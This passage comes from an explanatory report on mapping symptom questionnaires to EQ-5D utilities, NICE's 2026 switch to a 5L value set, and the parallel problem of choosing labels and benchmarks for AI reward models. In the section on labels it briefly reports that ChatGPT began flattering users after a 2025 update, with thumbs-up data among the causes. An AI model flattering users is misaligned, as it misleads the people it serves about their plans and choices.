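ISPOR, the international society of health economists that convened the task force, wanted common standards because different mapping methods were producing different cost-effectiveness results. Much of Wailoo and colleagues' advice concerns the data. The same patients must complete both measures at the same time, but they needn't come from a randomised trial. Trials often exclude the sickest patients and those with other diseases, while a patient registry is often larger and covers more of the health states in an economic model.

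The treatments that patients in the linking data receive can distort the equation. Suppose many of them take a drug that causes nausea, but the symptom measure covers only joint pain. Their utilities will be lower than their joint pain alone would explain, so an equation fitted to their data will predict utilities that are too low for patients who have never taken the drug.

The symptom measure and the EQ-5D also have to capture some of the same health problems, which economists call conceptual overlap. The overlap is clear in rheumatoid arthritis, where the standard disability questionnaire covers self-care, mobility and usual activities, as the EQ-5D does. It is less clear for eyesight, because the EQ-5D has no question about vision, although someone who sees badly may have trouble getting around or doing housework. Ara, Rowen and Mukuria (2017), in *The Use of Mapping to Estimate Health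 State Utility Values*, say that analysts shouldn't map when there is no overlap.

The task force says age belongs in nearly every mapping equation, even when its coefficient isn't statistically significant. People with the same symptoms often give different EQ-5D answers at 50 and at 80, and patients in a lifetime model grow older. Other variables should be included if there is a theoretical reason for them, even if the economic model doesn't use them. Omitting such a variable may cause the symptom coefficients to include its effect, and an analyst who keeps it can set it to a value that suits the new patients.

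Answers to separate questions usually predict preference scores better than a total score does, as Dakin and colleagues found with every model they tried. But an economist combining published trials often has only the totals, and so can't use an equation that needs 12 separate answers.

### What a mapping study should report

The task force's reporting list covers what later users need to work with the equation. They need every coefficient to make predictions, and one example prediction to check that they have programmed the equation correctly. They need the covariances between coefficients to rerun the economic model with other plausible coefficient values. To simulate individual patients, they also need the spread of the errors, since people with identical symptoms rarely report identical health.

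The task force puts little weight on summary measures of fit, because an equation may overestimate utility for patients with severe symptoms, underestimate it for those with mild symptoms, and still have a respectable average error. The task force therefore asks for a plot of average predicted and average observed utility at each level of the symptom measure. Petrou and colleagues published a separate checklist of reporting standards, MAPS, in 2015.

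### The dispute over a second dataset

Wailoo and colleagues decided against recommending that every mapping equation be tested on a second dataset. Often only one suitable dataset exists, and holding back part of it leaves fewer patients to fit the equation. It was also unclear which kind of test would be most informative. The later guide adds that splitting a dataset at random puts similar patients in both parts, so an equation with the wrong shape makes similar errors in each. As expected, linear regression on the knee data had a mean squared error of 0.0362 on the questionnaires used to fit it and 0.0363 on those from a held-out random quarter of patients.

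These are good arguments against splitting one dataset, but not against testing the equation on patients from a separate one. Doing so doesn't shrink the fitting sample, and it tests the assumption that all mapping depends on, that symptoms and utility are related in the new cases as they were in the linking data.

Dakin and colleagues had data from two sources, a trial that followed patients for years and a national programme that surveyed patients before surgery and six months after it, so they could compare the coefficients from each. Between 15% and 27% of the coefficients differed significantly. The question about work, for example, related differently to utility in the trial, probably because patients aged and retired during the follow-up. A random split of the pooled data would have hidden these differences.

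With samples that large, even trivial differences can be statistically significant, and these had little effect on the averages. The equation from the national programme predicted a mean utility of 0.665 for the trial's patients, whose actual mean was 0.654. The trial's equation predicted 0.496 for the programme's patients, whose actual mean was 0.503. The researchers then tested their final equation on 10,002 questionnaires from a London treatment centre, and the average error was 0.129, about the same as before. This is reassuring, but they had to run the test to find it out. Petrou and colleagues recommend doing such checks routinely. It seems reasonable to expect an external test whenever a suitable second dataset exists, and not to fault a study for omitting one otherwise.

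### A current example from liver disease

NASH-CHECK is a 28-question form about the symptoms and effects of a progressive liver disease linked to obesity and diabetes. It has no preference scores, so Robinson and colleagues used a European patient registry to map it to the EQ-5D-5L in seven countries, each with its own value set. After removing incomplete questionnaires, they had 1,798, some from the same people at different times. Their equations use nine NASH-CHECK scores, age and gender.

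The researchers had planned to use response mapping but found too few people with severe problems. In the French sample, for instance, nobody reported severe or extreme difficulty with self-care. They therefore compared several direct methods and chose a mixture model for every country. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between predicted and reported utility.

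| Country | Questionnaires | Error of chosen mixture model | Error of linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 114 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| France | 100 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Italy | 473 | 0.075 | 0.077 |
| Spain | 206 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Portugal | 122 | 0.086 | 0.091 |
| Netherlands | 112 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| United Kingdom | 671 | 0.133 | 0.131 |

The UK has the largest sample and the largest error. Its patients were in worse and more varied health, which made their scores harder to predict. Half of them reported no mobility problems, compared with 83% in France, where a guess close to 1 would be right for many patients. The researchers measured all of these errors on the same questionnaires they used to fit the equations, so errors in new patients may be larger. No second dataset existed because this was the first mapping study in liver disease that Robinson and colleagues knew of.

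The chosen model did not have the lowest mean absolute error in any of the seven countries. The researchers preferred mixture models because these better reproduced the whole spread of utilities, including the spike at 1. That is a sound reason for simulating individual patients with them. But most economic models apply one average utility to a whole group, and in the UK the chosen model's average was too high by 0.024, the largest such error of any model they tried. The error would cancel out if it affected treated and untreated patients equally. It matters if the model overestimates utility more in some health states than in others, so the plots of average utility at each symptom level are very useful. The article's figures show the spread of utilities instead.

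Overlap is a concern here too, because fatigue is important to these patients and the EQ-5D has no question about it. A drug that made them less tired would raise their predicted utility only to the extent that tiredness is associated with problems the EQ-5D does cover, such as trouble with usual activities.

### NICE's rules after August 2026

On 27 August 2026, NICE confirmed in an interim methods statement (PMG51) that it is adopting the new UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L. Lamb (2026) describes the decision for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. The old 3L value set is based on public preferences from the early 1990s, which NICE argued in its consultation probably no longer reflect what people think.

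The change reverses the direction of the most common kind of mapping. Until August, companies had to convert 5L answers to 3L utilities. Under the wording NICE proposed in the consultation, they use 5L answers directly and map old 3L answers to the 5L value set. In *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, Biz, Hernandez Alava and Wailoo (2026) found that this 3L-to-5L mapping raised the utilities in almost all cases across 39 past appraisal decisions.

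The conversion uses a response mapping model, fitted to data from people who had answered both the 3L and 5L versions, to predict answers on one version from answers on the other. It then applies the relevant value set. When the new values came out, the software needed an update but the statistical model didn't, as in the one-question example.

An analyst who has each patient's 3L answers converts them to 5L one by one and averages the results. Published trials often give only a mean, say 0.65, which doesn't correspond to any single health state. In their guide, Wailoo and colleagues recommend taking all the 3L utilities within 0.1 of the mean (here, 0.55 to 0.75), converting each to 5L, and averaging them with more weight on the closest ones. For means below 0.6, they recommend including utilities up to 0.4 either side.

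Mapping from symptoms remains a fallback. The proposed wording allows it when neither version of the EQ-5D is available from the trials or the literature. It counts as a departure from the "reference case", the standard methods that NICE expects. The company has to justify its choice of equation, show how well it fits, and report how the results change with other mapping equations. Many published equations predict 3L utilities. To use one now, an analyst must either refit it to 5L utilities or convert its predictions to 5L utilities with a second model, which adds a second source of error.

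The new rules apply only to evaluations that begin after the update. NICE said in the consultation that it won't reopen existing recommendations solely because of the new value set, so for years decisions based on 3L utilities will stand alongside new ones based on 5L.

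## What the missing preference is supposed to be

When NICE changed its value set, it also changed the number that a mapped utility has to match. The same answers from the same patients can produce quite different utilities, depending on whose values the analyst applies. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* (Schouten, Frederix and colleagues, 2026) showed this with 1,360 kidney patients from eight European countries. At the start of the trial, their average utility was 0.716 with the old UK values, 0.746 with the Dutch, 0.796 with the new UK values and 0.849 with the French. A mapping equation that predicted 0.75 for this group would be almost exactly right by the Dutch values but about 0.10 too low by the French.

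### Whose judgement, and of what

With the EQ-5D, patients describe their health and the general public values it. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) requires the values to come from a representative sample of the UK population. Researchers could instead ask patients to value their own current health, as Wailoo and colleagues mention in their guide. Someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years may value that life differently from someone imagining it. A model that accurately predicts patients' own valuations could therefore still give NICE the wrong values.

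It also matters which country's public supplies the values. Schouten and colleagues analysed a second trial, which tested exercise in women and a few men with advanced breast cancer in six countries. With German values for all patients, the Dutch patients had the second-highest average utility and the Polish patients the second-lowest. With each country's own values, the Polish patients had the highest average and the Dutch the lowest.

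Members of the same public also disagree, so somebody has to decide how to combine their answers. Suppose five people value a health state at 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and −0.7. The median is 0.8, but the mean is only 0.5 because one person considers the state much worse than being dead. Interviewing more people wouldn't settle which average to use. Devlin (2017), in *Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of ‘Average’ Preferences*, treats that choice as normative.

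AI developers face similar choices when they decide what to use as a label.

| Label | Who judges | What they judge | What they are deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater's choice | A worker who usually had no need for the answer | Two answers side by side | Which is better under the developer's instructions |
| Thumbs-up | The user who asked, if they bother to click | The one answer they received | Whether they like it at that moment |
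| Forum vote | Readers who happened to open the thread | One reply among several | Whether it deserves a vote |

Suppose someone asks whether to quit their job and sell candles, and the chatbot calls it a wonderful plan. The user may click thumbs up, while a paid rater whose instructions stress honesty may reject the answer. On a forum, the most popular reply may be a joke. A reward model could predict one of these labels very well and the other two badly. The choice of label can affect how a chatbot behaves. ChatGPT began flattering its users after a 2025 update, and OpenAI named thumbs-up data as one cause.

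### The "statistical alchemy" objection

Even when the analyst has chosen the right people and the right questionnaire, the predictor may measure something else. Round and Hawton (2017), in *Statistical Alchemy*, think this undermines mapping in general, and they compare it to turning cheap metals into gold. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A utility should express how much people value someone's health as a whole. Otherwise a health service can't use it to compare a knee drug with an asthma drug.
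2. Researchers choose a mapping equation because it predicts EQ-5D scores with a small average error.
3. A small error shows that scores on two measures go together. It doesn't show that the two measure the same thing.
4. They usually don't. A common asthma questionnaire covers symptoms, limits on activity, emotions and triggers in the environment, which only partly overlap with the EQ-5D's five questions. A clinical test covers even less.
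5. The analyst therefore can't tell which aspects of health a mapped score reflects and which it has lost.
6. The public valued descriptions that covered all five EQ-5D questions. If the mapped score has lost some of that content, the public might have valued what remains differently, so the score need not be anyone's valuation.

Round and Hawton conclude that researchers should stop using mapping to estimate preferences until they have a way to show that the resulting decisions are valid.

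They are right that a good fit doesn't show that two questionnaires measure the same thing, but an economic model only needs accurate mean utilities, as Wailoo and colleagues point out. Suppose 100 people with multiple sclerosis have the same score on a walking scale. Some are depressed, and the group's EQ-5D utilities range from 0.2 to 0.9, with a mean of 0.6. A good mapping equation predicts 0.6 for that score, which includes the effect of depression at the level typical of people who walk this well. The prediction may not match any single patient's utility, but it is an average of values that the public gave to complete descriptions of health. A trial that used the EQ-5D would report the same kind of average.

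This reply also applies to one of Round and Hawton's examples. They rightly note that being able to climb stairs again may do little for someone who lives in a bungalow, but if patients in the linking data are as likely to live in bungalows as the new patients are, the average already accounts for this.

The reply fails when a treatment changes one aspect of health without the others that usually go with it. Suppose that patients in the linking data who score ten points better on the walking scale have utilities 0.10 higher on average. Better walking accounts for 0.06 of this, and the other 0.04 is there because people who walk better also tend to be less depressed. The equation correctly predicts the average utility at each score, but it also predicts a gain of 0.10 for a drug that improves walking by ten points and does nothing for depression, when the true gain is 0.06. For a drug that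 relieves depression by the amount that usually accompanies those ten points, but doesn't improve walking, it predicts a gain of 0 instead of 0.04.

Round and Hawton make a similar point about treatment effects. They expect an equation based on a walking scale and one based on a fatigue scale to give different cost-effectiveness results for the same drug, and they note that researchers could test this. Surrogacy, discussed in a later section, is the condition that rules out such errors.

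The reply also doesn't help if the EQ-5D is the wrong target. Wailoo and colleagues advise against mapping to the EQ-5D in conditions where it is unsuitable, because even a perfect prediction would leave out what matters to patients. An average is useful for decisions about groups, such as whether to pay for a drug for thousands of people, but much less useful for finding out what one person wants. This is a bigger problem for reward models, because their scores pool the choices of many raters, while a chatbot answers one user at a time.

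A complete halt to mapping therefore seems excessive. Round and Hawton would prefer that researchers use an established preference-based questionnaire, which is good advice for new trials but can't help with old ones. They also propose comparing the two measures item by item before fitting an equation, which is more useful. In the walking example, the analyst would have seen from this comparison that the scale has no question about mood. Round and Hawton admit that nobody has established how much overlap is enough.

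### Preferences that form when someone asks

Often people have no preference to record until someone asks them for it, although this report has so far treated the missing preference as one they already had. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) bases the new UK values on a method called time trade-off. In its basic form, an interviewer describes a health state and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who says six years gives the state a utility of 0.6. Most people have never considered how many healthy years they would accept in place of ten years with moderate pain and slight anxiety, so they work out an answer during the interview.

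Psychologists call such preferences "constructed". If the interview helps create the preference, there is no earlier one for the answer to match, and a different question may produce a different answer without either being a mistake. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, gives an example. In time trade-off, people think about their own health, and the new values tend to favour treatments that extend life. But when researchers ask how the health service should set priorities for people near the end of life, many respondents put improving quality of life ahead of extending it. An analyst who wants to predict "what the public prefers" has to pick one of these questions.

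Interviewers can still let people reconsider their answers. Rowen and colleagues let participants point out values they would reconsider, and excluded those from the analysis. The resulting value set is closer to what people think on reflection than their first answers would be, although it still depends on the time trade-off question.

A chatbot user who receives one answer has no preference between it and another that they never saw. A rater who sees both forms a preference on the spot, perhaps because of tidy headings that the user would hardly have noticed. If the rater's choice would flip when the answers swap places, the rater has no stable preference to predict, and a more accurate reward model would only be better at predicting the effect of the answers' positions.

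### When clicks and considered judgement conflict

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which analysts infer from behaviour. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Twitter. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or otherwise engage with them.

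The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023. For each, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so by that measure they prefer it. Participants in the study rated the tweets selected by the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones. They rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower, and these tweets were also angrier. The study shows a conflict between two ways of judging a timeline. It doesn't show how often individuals click on things they would rather not see, because it doesn't compare each participant's clicks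 with their own ratings.

A third timeline that Milli and colleagues built complicates the view that people's considered answers are their real preferences and their clicks are a bad habit. It showed each user the ten tweets they had rated highest out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's timeline, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. The share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. People may want, on reflection, to hear less from their opponents. But the pool was small and Twitter's ranking had picked half of it, so users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them.

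The preference to predict depends on the decision. A company that wants to know which timeline keeps people on the site longest should predict their behaviour. If it wants to know which timeline users would choose for themselves, it should predict their considered judgement and treat clicks only as a predictor of that judgement. Milli and colleagues note that platforms mostly rank by engagement because they rarely observe stated preferences.

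Chatbot developers have the same choice. The 2023 post *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, expected companies to start learning from behaviour such as closing the tab halfway through an answer or asking for a new one. It classes these signals as revealed preferences and thumbs up or down as stated ones, and warns that what users want can differ from what they think they should be grading. A thumbs-up may therefore not be a considered judgement, even though the user gives it deliberately.

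### Public values thirty years apart

NICE had several reasons for replacing the old 3L value set. The UK population, its healthcare and its awareness of health issues had changed since the interviews behind that set in the early 1990s, and methods for interviewing people and modelling their answers had improved. Use of the 5L form was also growing. A 5L value set for England came out in 2018, but NICE rejected it after an independent review raised concerns about the data and the modelling.

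*EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied different value sets to the same 7,169 people's answers from a 2017 health survey. The average utility was 0.833 with the old values and 0.891 with the new ones. In the new values, anxiety or depression and usual activities count for relatively more, while mobility and self-care count for relatively less. Pain remains the most important, according to OHE.

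This doesn't prove that the public has changed its mind. Cheng and colleagues warn that the value sets also differ in the questionnaire, the people sampled, the interview method and the statistical model. The lowest possible utility was −0.594 in the old 3L set, −0.285 in the 2018 England set and −0.567 in the new UK one. If opinion alone explained these figures, the public would have become far less averse to the worst health state and then returned almost to its earlier view. Differences in method more plausibly explain much of that swing.

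The old values are the wrong target for a decision that is supposed to reflect current preferences, even if they are a fair record of what people said in the 1990s. An equation that predicts them perfectly has the same fault. The difference between the old and new values is large enough to affect decisions. When researchers re-examined 39 past decisions for NICE, the new values lowered the ICERs of cancer drugs by a median of 12%. For drugs that treat other conditions without extending life, such as those for migraine and psoriasis, ICERs rose by a median of 59%. With costs unchanged, a 59% rise means the drug adds 37% fewer QALYs.

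### Stating the target

A usable definition of the target preference specifies the population whose judgement counts, the object they judge, the question they answer, the date, and how to combine their answers. The table applies this to a drug trial and to a comparison of two chatbots.

| | Drug trial | Chatbot comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The trial's patients describe their health, and a representative sample of UK adults values it | People who asked the chatbot for help with a cover letter, each counted once |
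| Object | The patient's health six months into the trial | Two complete answers to the person's own request, with the chatbots' names hidden |
| Question | The EQ-5D-5L for patients, time trade-off for the public | "Which letter would you rather send?", after time to read both |
| Date | Month six for the descriptions, the value set published in 2026 for the values | Within a week of the request |
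| Result | Mean utility | Share who choose each chatbot |

Researchers can settle much of this beforehand, as they did in the valuation study behind the left-hand column. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, by Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, sets out a protocol that fixed the number of interviews at 1,200, the number of health states at 102 and the method as composite time trade-off.

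The definition is specific enough if another team could use it to collect the missing preferences without asking the analyst what it means. "Answers that users prefer" is too vague. Using the right-hand column of the table, a team could contact 200 of the people who wanted a cover letter, show them both versions and count how often the reward model had predicted their choice.

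## Measuring how closely predictions match human judgement

Suppose the team shows each of 200 people two versions of their cover letter, and the reward model correctly predicts 140 of their choices. Its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it ranks the preferred version higher, is 70%. Random guessing would get about 50%. With only 200 pairs, chance could move the result by about six points either way.

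Pairwise accuracy measures only whether predictions put two letters in the right order, so misjudging a near tie lowers it as much as preferring a useless letter to an excellent one. Whether 70% is good enough therefore depends partly on how the team will use the predictions.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows that pairwise accuracy can hide a lot of damage to a reward model. The researchers trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random share of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would hardly notice. But the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank steadily as they swapped more labels. For one of the models, swapping about 16% halved the gap.

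### Calibration

A Bradley–Terry model turns each score gap into a probability, so the team can also check its calibration. If the model is well calibrated, people choose the letters to which it gives an 80% chance about 80% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, use a common measure called the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with what people did:

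ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share chosen in bin b − average prediction in bin b|.

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin *b* and *n* is the total. Suppose the model gave its pick a 90% probability in 100 of the 200 pairs and was right in 75 of them. In the other 100, it gave its pick a 60% probability and was right in 65. Its accuracy is still 70%, and its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. The model is overconfident on its high-confidence pairs, which matters if the team plans to ask people only about the low-confidence ones.

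Good calibration also doesn't show that a model can predict which letter people will prefer. A model that gives both letters a 50% chance in every pair is perfectly calibrated if the order of the letters is random.

Thies and colleagues found that reward models that were better calibrated on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, also tended to be more accurate. The link was weakest for maths and for precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". They suggest that a small slip in these tasks can make an answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

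### Order and level

When the target preference is a number, such as a utility, analysts often report a correlation or a mean absolute error. The best proxy by one measure may not be the best by the other. In the invented data below, five groups of patients reported their utilities, and two proxies predicted each group's average.

| | Reported | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
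| Group 2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Group 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Group 4 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Group 5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Correlation with reported | | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Correlation measures how close the points are to a straight line, but not whether predictions equal human judgements along that line. Proxy A has a perfect correlation even though it doubles every difference between groups. It also ranks every pair of groups correctly, while Proxy B gives groups 1 and 2 the same score.

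Proxy A is the better choice for a clinic that wants to treat the worst-off group first, and Proxy B for a health service that wants to know whether a drug is worth its price. If the drug moves patients from group 1's state to group 5's, the true gain is 0.20. Proxy A predicts 0.40, which would halve the estimated cost per QALY, while Proxy B predicts 0.16, which would raise it by a quarter.

Mean absolute error ignores the direction of errors. A proxy that is 0.02 too high for everyone on the drug and 0.02 too low for everyone on placebo has a mean absolute error of only 0.02, but it overstates the drug's benefit by 0.04. That is more than the difference (0.03) between glucosamine and placebo in the trial described earlier. Dakin and colleagues' equations, by contrast, predicted sample averages much better than individual patients' utilities, because most of the individual errors cancelled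 out.

### Whole distributions

If half the raters give an answer 0 out of 4 and the other half give it 4, a proxy that predicts 2 for every rater matches the average exactly but misses the disagreement. Analysts who care about disagreement therefore compare the whole distribution of predicted ratings with the distribution of human ratings. One measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points by which ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In this example, the distance is 2.

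People often disagree about the same answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed a dataset in which several people rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings. The paper's reward model produces a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Its average distance from the human ratings was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that gave every answer the same spread.

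Which model matches human judgement better can depend on the distance measure. For ratings of correctness, the new model again had the smaller Wasserstein distance, but the baseline did slightly better on a measure that sums the differences in the share of people giving each rating, regardless of how far apart the ratings are.

A proxy can also match the overall distribution of preferences without predicting individual users' preferences correctly. If half of users prefer short answers and the other half prefer long ones, a proxy that swaps the two groups matches the distribution perfectly but mispredicts every user's preference.

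### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Whether 70% is a good result also depends on how predictable people are. If two raters who see the same pair agree 75% of the time, a model that matches a single rater's choice 75% of the time does as well as another person would. A model can sometimes do better than a person by learning which answer most people prefer, so the rate at which raters agree is not a ceiling.

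A model can match a single rater more often than two raters match each other, and how much more often depends on where the raters disagree. If 85% of raters prefer the same answer in every pair, two of them agree about 0.85² + 0.15² = 75% of the time, while a model that always picks the favourite matches a single rater 85% of the time. If raters are instead unanimous on half the pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 75% of the time, but no model can beat 75%, because any choice on the split pairs matches a rater only half the time. These are the two extremes, so when raters agree 75% of the time, the best possible model matches a single rater between 75% and 85% of the time.

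For HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues cite agreement of only about 63%. By the same reasoning, the ceiling on accuracy for that dataset is between 63% and 76%, so a reward model that gets 70% of its pairs right may have little room to improve.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on these comparisons. All ten had a ROC-AUC below 0.74. ROC-AUC measures how well scores separate chosen from rejected answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple features, including the answer's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84.

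That is surprisingly high, because by a similar calculation ROC-AUC shouldn't exceed about 0.79 when raters agree 63% of the time. Either the dataset's raters agree more often than that, or the extra features helped the model learn quirks of the dataset that have little to do with what people in general prefer.

The ceiling also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In MultiPref, another dataset that Wang and colleagues examined, raters took opposite sides on 46% of pairs when judging overall quality, but agreed completely on 87% of examples when judging harmlessness. A team can avoid much of the problem by asking several people about each pair and comparing the model's prediction with the majority choice, although evenly split pairs still have no right answer.

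A model with information about who is answering can also beat the ceiling, because it can predict that person's taste instead of the majority's. The limit is then how consistently the person answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Park and colleagues that used this standard. Park's team interviewed about 1,000 people, had a language model simulate each of them from the interview, and compared the simulated and real answers on a large social survey. The simulations predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants repeated them when they retook the survey two weeks later.

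The 85% score is the share of answers the simulations got right divided by the share that people repeat when asked again. If people repeat 80% of their answers, the simulations got 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% right. If people repeat only 60%, the simulations got 51% right. The ratio is a fair way to judge the method, but someone who wants to act on the predictions also needs the raw accuracy. Neither figure shows whether the errors are spread evenly or concentrated among, say, older people.

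### What reward-model benchmarks count as right

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks, many of which don't measure agreement with people's preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The table shows how the researchers decided which answer was good, and how the top model at publication, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, did in each domain.

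| Domain | What makes an answer right | Top model |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Two language models both judge it accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | A program confirms that it follows the instruction | 66.3 |
| Maths | It matches the majority of generated solutions, and a person has checked it | 77.6 |
| Safety | It complies or refuses as a rubric requires, and a person has checked it | 96.7 |
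| Focus | It answers the real prompt, not a slightly altered one | 98.4 |
| Ties | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow | 81.2 |

The model scored 84.1 overall on the benchmark, whose labels don't record which of two acceptable answers people liked better. Malik and colleagues deliberately left such preferences out because they are subjective and the benchmark was meant to test skills. It is therefore useful for finding reward models that recognise errors, but a score of 84 doesn't mean that the model predicts 84% of human choices.

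Reward models with the same benchmark score can differ widely in how well they predict human preferences. Wang and colleagues' comparison of reward models includes scores on RewardBench 2 and on the human-preference part of PPE, a benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and QRM-Gemma-2-27B both scored 76.7 on RewardBench 2, but on human preferences the first scored 64.2% and the second 52.3%, hardly better than guessing. Among the specialised reward models, a Skywork model with 78.2 on RewardBench 2 scored highest on human preferences, at 70.6%.

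*DualEval* (2026) reports results in a similar range. On pairs where human judges picked a clear winner, a public reward model predicted that winner 57% of the time for coding and 71% for maths, while a proprietary one did so 74% and 88% of the time. Leaving out ties makes this easier than predicting every judgement.

Newer benchmarks cover more specialised tasks. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can rank long research reports of similar length. The model that leads RewardBench 2 averaged only 61.6 on this test. General-purpose language models acting as judges did much better, led by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 78.9.

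The labels may have helped it, however. Language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored the reports against rubrics, and reviewers who had or were studying for PhDs removed only the cases where they completely disagreed with the result. A judge from the same family could do well partly because its preferences are similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) mentions an earlier legal benchmark whose labels come solely from language models, a limitation it shares with UltraFeedback.

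*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tests automated judges on a benchmark labelled entirely by people. Paid annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, choosing one answer or a tie on each of five criteria, such as truthfulness and overall quality. The best of the twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the annotators 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common label would match them 66.0% of the time.

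Accuracy makes the judges look worse than they are. Annotators called 95% of the pairs a tie on safety, so a judge that labelled every pair a tie would be 95% accurate without detecting any harmful answers. Mikhailov and colleagues also report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the three possible labels. Nine of the twelve judges score higher on macro-F1 than one that always chooses a tie.

The judges also made the same mistakes as each other. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 among the five best judges but only 0.28 between those judges and the annotators. In 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed, so agreement among judges doesn't guarantee that people would agree with them. Because the judges shared mistakes, a majority vote of several didn't beat the best single judge.

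Only one annotator labelled each pair, so we can't tell how close 68.8% is to the rate at which people agree with each other. The judges, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better. A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee good results in training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found only a weak correlation between rankings by benchmark score and rankings by training results.

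### Language models as survey respondents

Instead of surveying people, some researchers ask a language model to answer as a person would. They give the model a person's age, education and other characteristics, ask the question, and record the answer. The evidence for this method comes from surveys and experiments with human participants.

In the largest such comparison that Hullman and colleagues review, Cui and colleagues (2025) reran 156 published psychology and management experiments on language models. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

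Together, these figures are much less encouraging than the first one alone. A company might test 200 ideas on simulated customers, of which 100 would affect real customers and 100 wouldn't. At those rates, 81 of the effective ideas and 83 of the ineffective ones would produce a significant result, so the company would learn almost nothing about which ideas work.

The models' real performance is probably somewhat better than these percentages suggest. Each percentage is the highest that any model reached, and the two may come from different models. An effect that wasn't significant in people may also be real, because many behavioural studies have too few participants to detect small effects. Even so, a method that finds an effect in nearly every case can't be used to decide whether an effect exists.

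One likely cause is that simulated answers vary too little, as several studies in the review found. If a message raises people's support for a policy by 0.2 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standardised effect is 0.2. If simulated answers show the same rise but have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised effect is 0.4, and a sample a quarter of the size is enough to make it significant.

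Language models do better at ranking effects by size. Cui and colleagues compared simulated effects with human ones, as did another team that examined 70 survey experiments. The correlation was about 0.85 in one collection and 0.5 in the other, and the models overestimated the effects on average in both. This resembles Proxy A in the invented table, which got the order right but exaggerated the differences. A researcher with twenty possible messages and money to test three could reasonably use simulations to choose the three, then test those on people to measure how well they work.

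Accuracy also varies by topic and by group. Cui and colleagues' replication rate fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. In another study in the review, models prompted to answer as members of a demographic group gave responses closer to what outsiders expected of the group than to what its members said. This is a serious problem for using simulations to study people who are hard to reach.

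Some of the successes may reflect memorization. If a model's training data described an experiment, reproducing the result doesn't show that the model could predict a new one. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing people with language models. Only one of the studies tested the models on new scenarios alongside human predictions of the same results.

These comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover the models available in late 2026. Larger models have tended to imitate people better, so the 81% may well be out of date. It is less clear that the 83% would improve, since a model can get better at predicting the typical answer without giving answers as varied as people's. Replacing respondents altogether also depends on formal conditions, and no replication rate can show that they hold.

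### Equivalent sample size

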